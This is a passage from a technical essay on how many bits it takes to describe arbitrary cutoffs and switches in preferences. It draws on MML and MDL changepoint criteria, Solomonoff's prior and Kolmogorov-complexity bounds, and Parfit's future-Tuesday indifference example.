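The idea of stating a cutoff only roughly comes mainly from work on minimum message length (MML), the Bayesian method that Wallace and Boulton started. In *The Kindest Cut*, Baxter and Oliver derived message lengths for the boundaries between regions of data and found that the length needed for a boundary depends on how noisy the regions are and how clearly they differ. In the worker's example, a higher error rate affects both factors, since it makes each choice less predictable and brings the probabilities of working below and above the cutoff closer together.

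*Minimum Message Length Grouping of Ordered Data* (Fitzgibbon, Allison and Dowe, 2000) explains that when the boundary between two segments is blurred, a whole region of cut-points is plausible, so stating one exactly uses bits on a distinction that the data barely support. The extra bits make the cut look worse than it is, and the method therefore finds too few segments. Oliver, Baxter and Wallace had worked on formulas for the best precision, which use fewer bits to state blurred boundaries and more to state clear ones.

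Fitzgibbon and colleagues estimated the number of segments without stating the cut-points. For each number of segments, they added up the probabilities of all possible ways to cut the data. They chose the number with the largest total, then looked for the best places to cut. This method doesn't require choosing a precision for the cut-points. They call it unorthodox for MML, where the first part of a message should state every parameter one wants to estimate.

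Finding the best MML code for a cutoff is difficult even in a simple case. Fitzgibbon, Dowe and Allison (2002) consider a series of coin tosses in which the bias of the coin may have changed once, which is almost the same as the worker's problem. Under the two strictest versions of MML, the time needed to compute the code grows exponentially with the number of tosses, so they could apply these versions only to small samples and developed two faster approximations. The evenly spaced grid used above is a much simpler approximation, and it ignores any advantage of spacing the grid points unevenly.

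### Where the criteria disagree

Statisticians who look for changepoints usually minimise a measure of misfit plus a penalty that grows with the number of changepoints. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz compare several of these penalties for jumps in the mean of a noisy signal. Each jump adds two unknowns, its location and the new level of the signal. For a single jump halfway through 1,000 observations, the penalties in bits are:

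| Criterion | Penalty in general | Bits for one jump |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike (AIC) | constant | 2.9 |
| Schwarz (SIC or BIC) | log₂ n | 10.0 |
| Modified BIC | about 3/2 log₂ n, less for unequal segments | 13.9 |
| MDL | log₂ n for the location, ½ log₂ of each segment's length for its level, and a small term for the number of jumps | 14.9 |

The modified BIC comes from a Bayesian calculation by Zhang and Siegmund and the MDL penalty from counting code lengths, yet they differ here by only one bit, which is for the number of jumps. Both differ much more from the standard BIC, because of how it treats the location. MDL adds 10 bits for the location and about 4 for the new level, while BIC adds ½ log₂ n for every parameter, which is five bits each for the location and the level. Lu and colleagues criticise both AIC and BIC for treating all parameters alike, and suspect that this is why MDL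 often does better at finding such changes.

The worker's cutoff introduces no new level, because the error rate is the same on both sides. It adds only the penalty for its location, which is 5 bits under BIC and 10 under MDL. The grid calculation and Merhav's theorem both support the 10-bit figure for a sharp cutoff.

Lu and colleagues derive log₂ N from the rule for whole numbers with a known upper bound, rather than from how precisely the data can locate the changepoint. The two arguments give the same result for a time series because each time has one observation, so the number of possible changepoints equals the number of observations. The results can differ for the worker, because counting whole-dollar levels gives ten bits for any number of choices, while the data may justify only 5.5.

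A smaller penalty may still be large enough. Yao proved that, given a fixed upper limit on the number of changepoints, BIC finds the right number with a probability approaching 1 as n grows. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz go through the proof and point out that log n is about the smallest penalty per changepoint for which it works. Larger penalties also work if they grow more slowly than n, but they make real changes harder to detect. AIC's constant penalty is too small for the proof, and in practice AIC often finds far too many changes. So the theory for very large samples rules out AIC but doesn't show whether BIC or MDL is better.

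Fitzgibbon and colleagues compared four criteria on samples of 20 to 320 observations. In their simplest data set, the segments had equal lengths, the noise had variance 1, and the mean rose by 1 at each cut. They generated 500 samples for each number of cuts. The table shows how many of those samples each criterion gave the correct number of cuts for.

| True number of cuts | Summing over cut-points | Imprecise cut-points | MDL | BIC |
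|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 467 | 464 | 483 | 453 |
| 1 | 360 | 337 | 315 | 365 |
| 2 | 252 | 229 | 177 | 229 |
| 4 | 127 | 89 | 49 | 80 |
| 6 | 54 | 56 | 3 | 9 |

MDL, with its large penalty, was the best criterion when the data had no cuts, but it did worst when there were cuts to find, mainly because of small samples. With 40 observations and one cut, MDL was right in 35 of 100 samples, compared with 69 for summing over cut-points. With 320 observations and one cut, MDL was right in 98, more often than any other criterion. With six cuts, it did badly even on 320 observations.

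The results also depend on the data set. When the means, variances and cut-points were random, the version with imprecise cut-points found the correct number of cuts more often than the version that summed over cut-points. BIC also did better than summing for one to four cuts. With two cuts, it was correct in 209 samples, compared with 157 for summing. In small samples, summing did clearly better on Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from the true one. With one cut and 20 observations, the average distance was 0.59 for summing and between 4.7 and 5.8 for the others. But with two cuts and 320 observations, summing was the worst of the four. The simulations support not stating cut-points exactly when data are scarce, but they don't show that one penalty is best everywhere.

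C4.5 measures the benefit of a decision-tree test in bits per case, so it divides Quinlan's log₂(N − 1) bits by the N cases and subtracts log₂(N − 1)/N from the gain. Fayyad and Irani had used the same term in 1993. The deduction is 0.066 bits per case for 100 cases and 0.010 for 1,000. It depends only on the number of possible thresholds, so a threshold that separates two classes cleanly gets the same deduction as one where the classes overlap, even though an MML code would state the second with fewer digits.

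Quinlan also noticed that the deduction can affect where the threshold goes. C4.5 normally divides the gain of a test by a quantity that is largest when the test splits the cases equally. If C4.5 uses this ratio to choose the threshold, the deduction lowers the ratio least for an equal split, which shifts the threshold towards the middle of the data for no good reason.

MDL penalties of this kind are still in use in 2026, for example by Ng and colleagues. Their method scans the series for candidate changepoints, uses MDL to decide which to keep, and then refines their locations. The MDL step adds the logarithm of each segment's length, and half that logarithm for each real-valued parameter. Jumps and kinks get the same term for location, although by the precision argument a kink's location needs only half as many bits. A kink's description is shorter in another way, because the parameter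 curves on its two sides have to meet.

Small details of such formulas can matter as much as the choice between BIC and MDL. Ng and colleagues add a term for every segment, even when a series has no changepoints and the receiver already knows the length of its only segment. If 427 of the worker's 1,000 choices lie below the cutoff and 573 above it, these terms total 17.9 bits with the cutoff and 10.0 without it, so the location adds only 7.9 bits instead of 10. Their formula also contains log m, where m is the number of changepoints. This term is minus infinity when m is zero, so the formula, taken literally, always selects no changepoints. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found the same problem in the 2006 criterion by Davis and others, on which this formula builds. Replacing m with m + 1 corrects it.

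## What Solomonoff's prior charges for a single switch

So far, the length of the numeral for a cutoff has depended on a code that sender and receiver chose. Solomonoff's prior M depends less on this choice because it gives weight to every program for a universal machine, including programs that decode the uniform and Elias codes. Under M, a switch at position l makes a preference function about 2^K(l) times less probable, where K(l) is the length of the shortest program that prints l. The penalty is therefore K(l) bits, up to a constant that doesn't depend on l.

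### A switch as the first departure from a sequence

M assigns probabilities to strings, so we again write the preference function as a string of 1s (keep working) and 0s (stop), leaving out the worker's errors. Positions start at 0, and position l stands for earnings of l dollars. U0 is then 1111…, and U1 first differs from it at its cutoff, position 437.

In this section, the levels have no upper limit because the result contains an unspecified constant. With only 1,024 levels, a large enough constant would make almost any claim of this kind true.

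The argument works for any computable sequence, meaning one that some program prints symbol by symbol without end. Call the sequence α, and let d_l be the string that matches α before position l and ends with the wrong symbol at l. If α is U0, then d_3 is 1110, and d_437 is 437 ones followed by a zero. M(d_l) is the prior probability that a sequence starts with d_l.

### The upper bound

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, prove the bound as a step in a lemma with another purpose. They had limited how badly M can still predict after l observations, and their limit contained the term K(l). The lemma gives examples in which a term of this order is unavoidable. The step that matters for the cutoff is

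M(d_l) ≤ C · 2^−K(l) for every l,

where C depends on α but not on l.

The proof starts from the fact that no departing string is the beginning of another. For example, 111110 has a 1 at position 3, where 1110 has a 0. The machine's output can therefore begin with at most one of the strings d_0, d_1, d_2 and so on, so their probabilities M(d_l), one for each possible place of first departure, add up to at most 1.

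The departing strings also form a decidable set, since an algorithm can check whether a string differs from α only in its last symbol. Given l, it can also construct d_l and compute lower bounds on M(d_l) that rise towards the true value as it runs more programs for longer.

The last step applies the coding theorem, which Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, credits to Levin. In the form needed here, it concerns any probabilities P(l) that add up to at most 1 and that an algorithm can approximate from below. For all of them,

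K(l) ≤ −log₂ P(l) + a constant.

Setting P(l) = M(d_l) and rearranging gives the bound.

If an algorithm could compute P(l) exactly, the coding theorem would follow from Kraft's inequality, because each l could get a codeword of −log₂ P(l) bits, rounded up. But the algorithm only has estimates, which may still rise after it has assigned a codeword. The proof in *The Coding Theorem: A Link between Complexity and Probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, solves this by giving the same item several codewords, and the method also works for P(l). Each time the estimate for l first passes a threshold 2^−n, l gets a new codeword of n + 1 bits. Suppose the estimate ends up between 1/8 and 1/4. The shortest codeword for l then has four bits, at most two more than −log₂ P(l). A codeword of k bits adds 2^−k to the sum in Kraft's inequality, so all the codewords for l together add at most 1/16 + 1/32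 + … = 1/8, which is no more than P(l). Since the P(l) add up to at most 1, the whole sum stays within the limit of 1 that the inequality sets. To decode a codeword, a program repeats the whole procedure until some l receives that codeword. The length of this program is part of the constant.

The decoder must contain a program for α, so C can be large if α is complicated. For U0, that program is very short.

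M(d_437) covers every way of departing from U0 at 437 dollars. The worker might prefer to stop from 437 on, as under U1, or to stop only at 437 and work again from 438. A second switch might follow at 806. The bound applies to the combined probability of all these preferences, so temporary departures are penalized too.

### The lower bound

A short program shows that the one-switch preference gets nearly as much probability as the upper bound allows:

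```
follow α up to position l, then print the reverse of α
```

A program for the one-switch sequence consists of a fixed part of b bits and the shortest self-delimiting program for l, which takes K(l) bits. Random coin tosses produce this program with probability 2^−(K(l) + b), so M assigns the sequence a probability of at least 2^−b · 2^−K(l).

Both bounds contain the factor 2^−K(l), so the sequence with one permanent switch at l has at least a fixed share of the probability of all departures at l, however large l is.

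Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a lower bound on the probability that a sequence departs from α at position l, given that it has followed α so far. The bound holds even if α is not computable. Hutter takes every program that prints the sequence up to l and puts a fixed instruction of b bits and the shortest program for l, which has K(l) bits, in front of it. The longer program simulates the original up to l and then prints the other symbol. Together, the longer programs have 2^−(K(l) + b) times the weight of the originals, and this factor is the lower bound. For a sequence of ones, Hutter also proves a matching upper bound, so after n ones, the probability that M gives to a zero is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

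The two bounds agree because, for a first departure from a computable sequence, −log₂ M(x) and the length of the shortest program for x differ by at most a constant. Summing over all programs instead of counting only the shortest therefore saves only a bounded number of bits on an arbitrary cutoff. In general, the two quantities can differ by more than a constant, as Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction*.

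### How large K(l) is

According to Hutter, K(l) is at most log₂ l + 2 log₂ log₂ l plus a constant. For l = 437, the first two terms add up to about 15 bits. The Elias delta code, whose lengths follow this formula, also uses 15 bits for 437.

For most l, K(l) is also at least log₂ l, where "most" means that the share of such numbers among the first N approaches 1 as N grows. This follows from Kraft's inequality, by which the values 2^−K(l) add up to at most 1. Each l ≤ N with K(l) below log₂ l contributes more than 1/N to that sum. Because the sum is finite, the total contribution of all numbers above a threshold approaches zero as the threshold grows, so the share of numbers up to N with K(l) below log₂ l also approaches zero.

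A comparison with Laplace's rule shows why the penalty has to grow at least this fast for most l. Laplace's rule, an old method for predicting repeated events, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that a zero follows n ones. After 437 ones this is 1/439, or 8.8 bits. These probabilities decline so slowly that their sum over all n is infinite. Applied to a worker who has preferred to work at 437 levels, the rule implies that the preference has only a one-in-two chance of lasting for the next 438. The probability that it lasts for all higher levels is zero, so no number of observations could support U0. M gives U0 a positive probability from the start, and the probabilities of a later departure have a finite sum.

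### Round, derived and arbitrary cutoffs

Some large numbers have short descriptions, and K(l) is far below log₂ l for them. The uniform and Elias codes don't reflect this for round decimal numbers such as 500. Suppose instead that the codeword for a cutoff starts with one bit for whether it is a multiple of 100. A cutoff at 0 would mean that the worker never prefers to work, so 1,023 possible cutoffs remain, of which ten are multiples of 100. The lengths are then:

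| Cutoff | Bit for "multiple of 100?" | Choice within the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | log₂ 10 = 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 437 | 1 | log₂ 1,013 = 10.0 | 11.0 |

The numeral for 437 takes one bit more than in the uniform code, and 500 takes 5.7 bits fewer. With the six other bits from the worker's language, a cutoff adds 17 bits at 437 and 10.3 bits at 500. A prior based on this code makes a cutoff at 500 about a hundred times as likely as one at 437.

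The gap can be much wider for larger numbers. Suppose the first bit of a code shows whether the number is a power of two. If it is, the exponent follows in gamma code, and if it isn't, the number follows in delta code. In this code, 2^20, or 1,048,576, takes 1 + 9 = 10 bits, while a 20-bit number that isn't a power of two, such as 777,619, takes 1 + 28 = 29 bits.

Hutter discusses the same effect in forecasts. Under M, a long regularity is more likely to break on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. He admits that this looks odd, but points out that people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000. Most simple dates pass without incident, and the total probability of all breaks is limited, so the increase can't be large at many of them. The effect requires knowing where the count starts. An observer who doesn't know how much the worker had earned before the first recorded job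 has to average over the possible starting amounts, which largely removes the advantage of 500.

A cutoff can also have a short description if it follows from something the receiver already knows. Suppose the receiver knows that a standard job pays 23 dollars. Nineteen such jobs pay 437 dollars. There are 44 positive multiples of 23 below 1,024, so picking this one takes about 5.5 bits, plus a bit or so to specify the method. Hutter handles background knowledge by putting it on an extra input tape, which can shorten descriptions and never lengthens them by more than a constant.

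Without such knowledge, writing 437 as 19 × 23 doesn't shorten its description. Two factors below 32 take five bits each, as many in total as the ten-bit numeral, and the sender would still have to specify multiplication. Every number has some special properties, but naming one usually takes as many bits as it saves.

In this sense, a cutoff c is arbitrary if it has no description shorter than its digits, so K(c) is at least about log₂ c. By this standard, 500 is less arbitrary than 437, and a random number of a million digits is about as arbitrary as a number of that size can be. The definition is precise only for large numbers, because K(c) is defined only up to a constant that depends on the machine. Only data on people's choices can show whether their actual cutoffs are round.

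### Digits that don't affect behaviour

Because the worker earns whole dollars, all cutoffs from 436.01 to 437 dollars are the same rule. If a language requires the sender to state cutoffs in cents, U1 therefore has a hundred descriptions, each with a numeral for one of 102,400 amounts. M adds up the weights of all of them:

100 × 1/102,400 = 1/1,024.

This is the weight of a single ten-bit numeral, so stating the cents doesn't change the total. Each further decimal place splits every description into ten, each with a tenth of the weight, so the total stays the same. Even a program that computes 139π and uses the result, about 436.68, as the cutoff contributes to U1.

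MDL can also avoid the bits for the cents, but only if the sender chooses a coarser grid. M requires no choice of precision because it adds the weights of all programs that lead to the same behaviour.

Hutter proves a general version of this. Let f be a simple computable function that maps descriptions to what they describe, such as one that rounds an amount in cents up to the next dollar. Then the sum of 2^−K(x) over all x that f maps to y equals 2^−K(y), up to a constant factor. He uses this result to show that M, unlike a uniform prior, hardly depends on how finely one divides the hypotheses. For example, an observer who records ravens as black, white or coloured gets almost the same prior for blackness as one who records only whether they are black.

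Solomonoff thought of adding up descriptions early on. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts that his 1960 report first gave an object the probability 2^−N if its shortest description had N digits, which caused technical problems. He also thought that if a sequence has several descriptions, each should affect its probability.

Nate Soares argues along similar lines in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. He objects that K measures only the shortest code for a function, although having many codes is another way to be simple. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* therefore starts from the probability that random code produces a hypothesis. The coding theorem shows that for finite outputs, the two measures differ by at most a constant number of bits, because a program can turn many long descriptions into a short one. *Low Temperature Solomonoff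 Induction* describes such a program, which tries all settings of the superfluous bits, sorts the results by how often each occurs, and picks one by its place in the list. For the worker, it would run through the 102,400 cutoffs in cents and find 1,024 different preference functions, so picking one takes ten bits. The program may take an enormous amount of time to run, but neither K nor M penalises that.

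### Whether the prior counts simplicity twice

The opening post of the forum discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* raises a doubt about the size of the penalty when programs are added up. If a 1,000-bit program makes some prediction, adding dead code, which never runs, can turn it into nearly 2^1000 different 2,000-bit programs that make the same prediction. A rival prediction whose shortest program has 2,000 bits has far fewer programs of that length. Simple predictions therefore seem to have an exponential advantage even before M weights each n-bit program by 2^−n. If so, the weights would reward simplicity a second time.

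One reply is that the longer program can contain dead code too. Each padded version of the short program has a counterpart with the same padding that is 1,000 bits longer, so the ratio between the two predictions remains 2^1000. Another participant calculates that the padded versions of the short program add little to its total weight, since each has a tiny weight. A third reply is that the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so any probability distribution over them has to fall at least exponentially. On this view, 2^−n is the mildest possible penalty on length.

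Hutter's derivation of M shows why nothing is counted twice. He pads all programs with arbitrary bits to a common length and gives each padded string the same weight. In the worker's language, U0's description has 2 bits and U1's has 18. Of all 30-bit strings, 2^28 start with U0's description and 2^12 with U1's. U0 therefore gets 2^16 times the weight of U1, as the 16-bit difference in code length implies. With 40-bit strings, the counts are 2^38 and 2^22, which give the same ratio. Weighting an unpadded n-bit description by 2^−n is a shortcut for counting its padded strings.

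The opening post is therefore right that equal weights for all programs below some huge length would favour short programs almost as strongly as M does. The author later says that this was the main point. It follows that the exponential penalty needs no separate assumption, but not that M applies the penalty twice.

Counting the padded strings and then multiplying by 2^−n would apply the length penalty twice. Each bit would divide a program's weight by four, and U0 would be ahead by 2^32 instead of 2^16. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* examines steeper penalties of this kind and finds that they make the result depend on superficial features of the language. At the normal rate, adding a bit that does nothing creates two versions of a program, each with half the original weight, so the total stays the same. If each bit divides the weight by four, the total falls by half. A whole-dollar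 numeral for 437 would then carry a penalty of 20 bits, but the hundred numerals in cents would together carry a penalty of 26.6 bits, although the worker's behaviour is identical.

Sterkenburg has other reasons to doubt that M supports a preference for simplicity. He points out that, with suitable machines, random bits from a different source, such as a biased coin, would produce the same class of priors. Short programs would then not automatically be the likely ones. He thinks M predicts well because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and he finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation.

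Even if he is right, the penalty on a late switch remains. The proof of the upper bound uses only the facts that first departures at different positions are mutually exclusive and that an algorithm can approximate their probabilities from below. It doesn't depend on the lengths of the programs that produce M. Any prior in Sterkenburg's class meets both conditions, so its probability for a departure at l is also at most a constant times 2^−K(l).

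### Bounds instead of exact values

K is uncomputable. If an algorithm could compute it, a short program could use that algorithm to find and print the smallest number whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be only a few hundred or thousand bits long, which contradicts the number's complexity.

An observer can only approach K(l) from above, by running all programs side by side and noting the shortest one that has printed l so far. A shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print l. A failed search for a short description therefore doesn't show that a cutoff is arbitrary, though finding one would show that it isn't.

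Every figure for a particular cutoff is therefore an upper bound from some code. The code with a bit for multiples of 100 shows that K(437) is at most 11 bits plus the length of a program that decodes it. A better code might give a smaller number, and the penalty under M would then be smaller too.

Forecasts are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two M values. Sterkenburg explains that estimates of this ratio still converge, but that a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

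There is also a lower bound for cutoffs as a group, which contains no unknown constant. First departures at the 1,024 levels are mutually exclusive, so on any machine their probabilities add up to at most 1. At most 128 of them can therefore have a probability of 1/128 or more, and the average of −log₂ M(d_l) over all levels is at least ten bits. The average penalty relative to U0 is that average minus the bits for U0 itself, which are two in the worker's language. A machine can give 437 more probability, but only by leaving less for the other levels.

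## One switch compared with many

U3 has three arbitrary cutoffs, at 112, 437 and 806 dollars, where U1 has one. U3's cutoffs take fewer than three times as many bits as U1's, and the cutoffs of a preference with a hundred switches take fewer than a hundred times as many. For some preferences with very many switches, the number of bits is much lower than the number of switches multiplied by the bits for U1's single cutoff.

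The worker's 1,024 levels leave 1,023 places for a switch. The number of ways to choose k of n places is the binomial coefficient

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!).

The sender and receiver can agree on a numbered list of all these choices. The sender then transmits one number from the list, which takes log₂ C(1,023, k) bits. The receiver also needs to know k to use the right list. In the worker's language, the opening codeword gives k, because it is the gamma codeword for k + 1.

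| Switches k | Bits for the places | Per switch | Bits for k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 3 | 22.0 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 9.1 | 5 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 78.1 | 7.8 | 7 | 85.1 |
| 100 | 467.9 | 4.7 | 13 | 480.9 |
| Wholly arbitrary pattern | 1,024 | about 2 | none | 1,024 |

For the last row, the sender writes one symbol for each level, 1 for working and 0 for stopping, and doesn't need to count the switches. On average, such a pattern switches at half the places.

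The rest of the description takes five bits, as for U1, however many switches there are. U0 takes two bits in all, so the difference from U0 is always three bits more than the sum in the table. The difference is 16 bits for one switch, as before, 25 for two and about 88 for ten.

On the Bayesian view, the seven-bit codeword for k = 10 assigns a prior probability of 1/128 to there being ten switches, wherever they are. The other 78 bits specify the places, dividing that probability among about 3 × 10²³ possible sets. A many-switch gerrymander is improbable mainly because its switches occupy one particular set of places out of so many.

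### Why each further switch adds fewer bits

Ten ten-bit numerals would take 100 bits, yet 78 are enough for ten switches. A list of numerals also records their order, which has no effect on the preference. "112, 437, 806" and "806, 112, 437" both describe U3. Ten numbers can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so the list wastes log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits. With a hundred cutoffs, the order wastes 525 of the 1,000 bits. Another seven bits allow for lists that repeat a cutoff, which the sender never needs.

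This leads to a simple approximation. If k is much smaller than n, the number of possible sets is close to nᵏ/k!. Stirling's formula, in its roughest form, puts k! at (k/e)ᵏ, where e is about 2.718. Together they give

log₂ C(n, k) ≈ k (log₂(n/k) + log₂ e),

or log₂(n/k) + 1.44 bits per switch. For ten switches the approximation gives 8.1 bits each, compared with the exact 7.8, and for a hundred it gives 4.8 instead of 4.7. It is always slightly too high, and it is worst for a single switch, where it gives 11.4 bits instead of 10.

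The two terms make sense if the sender goes through the levels from the bottom up and states how far away the next switch is. The average distance is about n/k, and a number of that size has about log₂(n/k) binary digits. Randomly scattered switches are sometimes much closer together or further apart than that, and allowing for this variation takes the other 1.44 bits.

The saving compared with log₂ n bits per switch is about log₂ k − 1.44 bits per switch, where k is the number of switches. For fixed k, this saving doesn't grow with n, so it is compatible with Merhav's bound of log₂ n bits per transition.

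Going from k switches to k + 1 adds log₂((n − k)/(k + 1)) bits to specify their places. The second switch adds 9.0 bits, the third 8.4, the eleventh 6.5 and the hundred-and-first 3.2. The first switch adds the most, 16 bits, partly because those bits include describing the comparison, the variable and the reversal, which the later switches share.

A cleverer code could shorten the descriptions of only a few sets of places. By the counting argument for strings, any prefix code, including the shortest programs on any universal machine, can save more than m bits on at most a fraction 2^−m of the sets. Fewer than one ten-switch set in a million therefore has a description of its places shorter than 58 bits. Cutoffs are "unrelated", in a precise sense, to the extent that no description of the whole set is much shorter than log₂ C(n, k) bits.

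### New preferences and returning ones

The segments between the worker's switches need no description of their own, but the segments of richer preferences do. In the earlier example of a person who ranks twenty ways to spend the day, an arbitrary ranking takes about 61 bits. If ten switches each bring in an unrelated ranking, the new rankings take about 611 bits, in addition to the 78 bits that specify where the switches occur.

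Suppose instead that the person has just three rankings and switches back and forth between them. The sender describes each ranking once, so the second and third add about 122 bits compared with someone who always keeps the first. Because the receiver already has the descriptions, the sender needs just one bit at each of the ten switches to say which of the other two rankings comes next. The two extra rankings and the ten choices together take about 132 bits instead of 611.

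Shamir and Costello (2004), in *Universal lossless coding for sources with repeating statistics*, prove a lower bound that divides the bits in much the same way. They consider sequences whose statistics change abruptly at unknown times and occasionally return to earlier values. They call each set of values a state. The worker's probability of working on would be a state with a single component, for example, and it might alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. If the number of states s is not too large, the smallest achievable redundancy is the sum of three terms:

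- ½ log d bits for each unknown component of each state, where d is the average number of symbols that a state covers in the whole sequence
- log m bits for each unknown transition time, where m is the average length of a segment
- log s bits for each repetition of a state

For example, a sequence of 1,000 choices might have ten segments of 100 that alternate between two states. Each state covers 500 choices, so describing both states takes 2 × ½ log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The nine transitions take 9 × log₂ 100, or about 60 bits. Eight of the segments repeat an earlier state, at one bit each, which brings the total to about 77 bits. A code that treated every segment as new would replace the 9 bits for the states and the 8 for the repetitions with 10 × ½ log₂ 100, or about 33 bits, for a total of about 93. These figures are rough because the theorem describes long sequences. With exactly two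 states that always alternate, a code could also omit the eight repetition bits, as the worker's language does.

The transition term contains the segment length m instead of the sequence length n. Since m is roughly n/k, the saving is the same as in the approximation for unrelated cutoffs, whether or not any states return. States that return shorten only the description of what lies between the switches.

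Shamir and Costello find that this saving disappears when s is large enough compared with m. The bound is then the same as for sequences without repetition, with ½ log m bits for each component in each segment and log m bits for each transition. Picking one state from a very long list can take as many bits as describing it again. The person with three rankings of 61 bits each has far too short a list for this to happen.

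Like Merhav's bound, this one allows rare exceptions. A regular arrangement of transitions is one, because a code can take advantage of the regularity.

### Regular patterns with many switches

The number of bits needed to describe the switches' places rises only up to 511 switches, so the increase shown in the table does not continue indefinitely. By the formula behind the table, going from k switches to k + 1 adds log₂((n − k)/(k + 1)) bits, which is zero for the step from 511 to 512. Each further switch shortens the description, because fewer places without a switch remain. With 1,023 switches, only one set is possible, so describing their places takes no bits.

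Under this preference, the worker continues at every even number of dollars and stops at every odd number. The opening codeword takes 21 bits because it encodes the number 1,023, and the whole description takes 26. A preference with two unrelated cutoffs takes 27. Although the worker's language was not designed for regular patterns, it describes the preference with 1,023 switches in fewer bits than the one with two.

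Other regular patterns need a richer language. Suppose the worker wants to work except on every seventh day. The variable is now the number of the day, and there are two switches a week for as long as the count continues. The sender can specify all of them by stating the period, seven days, and the phase, which is the position of the free day in the cycle. If both sides know that the period is at most eight days, stating the period takes three bits. The phase takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, for a total of about six bits. In gamma code the period takes five bits, for a total of 7.8.

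To compare this preference with U1, we can put one bit in front of every description in the worker's language, with 0 for a list of switches and 1 for a repeating pattern. U0 then takes 3 bits and U1 takes 19, so the difference is still 16. Suppose the day is one of the language's eight variables. The weekly preference takes one bit for the form, three for the variable, 7.8 for the period and phase, one for the preference on the special day, and one to say that the other days have the reverse preference. The total is 13.8 bits, so an endless series of weekly switches takes about five fewer bits to describe than U1's single arbitrary cutoff at 437 dollars.

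This result doesn't depend on the number of switches. Over 1,024 days, a free day every week produces about 292 switches. If they were unrelated, their places alone would take about 877 bits. They take fewer bits because a single pair of numbers determines them all. The same applies to patterns that aren't periodic. A preference that reverses at every square number of dollars has 31 switches below $1,024, at 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 961. If these were unrelated, their places would take about 197 bits, but a program can compute them by squaring each whole number, without storing any individual cutoff.

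Some periodic preferences take many bits, however. If the worker wants every 437th day off, and both sides know only that the period is at most 1,024 days, the period takes ten bits and the phase another 8.8. The total is almost twice what the numeral for a single cutoff takes, because the rule contains two arbitrary numbers. Exceptions to a regular pattern also take bits. Suppose the worker wants the weekly day off, except on three unrelated occasions out of 146. Specifying those three takes log₂ C(146, 3), or about 19 bits, more than the whole weekly rule.

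The penalty depends on how many independent arbitrary numbers a preference contains and how long each one is. The number of switches is a good guide to the penalty only if each switch needs its own number, as in a many-switch gerrymander.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

A well-known example from philosophy follows a weekly rule. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about all parts of his future except Tuesdays. He never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday, so he would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, though, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

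Parfit rules out the usual explanations by stipulating that the man knows the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is merely part of a conventional calendar. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because the fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

An exception for Tuesdays makes a preference longer, as an ad hoc exception does a scientific theory, but the addition is small, so complexity seems a poor explanation of the irrationality. A receiver who knows the calendar needs only 2.8 bits to pick out Tuesday from the seven days. With the sizes from the worker's language, the comparison, the variable and the changed preference add another six, for a total of about nine bits. Restricting the indifference to future Tuesdays requires a second comparison, with the present day. This takes about five more bits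 but no numeral, because the man counts from the present. The total is then about 14 bits, still below the 16 for a cutoff at 437 dollars. If the receiver doesn't know the calendar, stating the period takes five more bits in gamma code, which makes the exception slightly longer than that cutoff.

Parfit acknowledges that the preference is purely imaginary. Knowing a lot about human beings would therefore lead an observer to give it a far lower probability than these 14 bits imply, even though the rule is short.

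Sharon Street defended the coherence of such preferences in her 2009 essay *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, places her among philosophers who think that only a person's present desires are a basic source of reasons. On this view, someone who doesn't care now about next Tuesday's agony has no reason now to avoid it, unless some other present desire provides one. Shemmer takes a middle position, that future reasons only sometimes count in the present.

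Street's defence depends on how we imagine the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, reports that she separates two readings. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so he schedules the agony on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday. In the second, he stays indifferent during Tuesday itself, which removes the conflict. Street argues that this second man is not so obviously irrational when we picture him in detail. He feels the pain but remains calm about it, and so may not suffer in the ordinary way.

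The post objects that this changes the example. In Street's version the man, called Indy, has a regular psychological cycle that happens to make him detached on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he no longer minded pain and conclude that it was Tuesday. His preference may depend on how the pain feels rather than on the day. To separate the two, the post has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, produced by a machine that controls his whole experience and prevents any detachment. Indy either picks Wednesday, which shows that he isn't indifferent to Tuesdays, or picks Tuesday and no longer seems reasonable.

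The objection is a good one against using Indy to defend Parfit's original man, but it changes the number of bits very little. The description of a preference that refers to Tuesday as such must include the day. The description of Indy's preference need not, but a description of his psychology must then include the weekly cycle, with the same period and phase. Of Street's two readings, the one without a change at midnight has the shorter description, because it omits the comparison with the present day.

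Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson also reject Parfit's general view of such preferences. In *Pure Time Preference* (2011), they argue that it is not always irrational to prefer one time to another merely because of when it is. They allow that a difference in time may not be a rational ground for a preference, but suggest that it can still be a neutral one.

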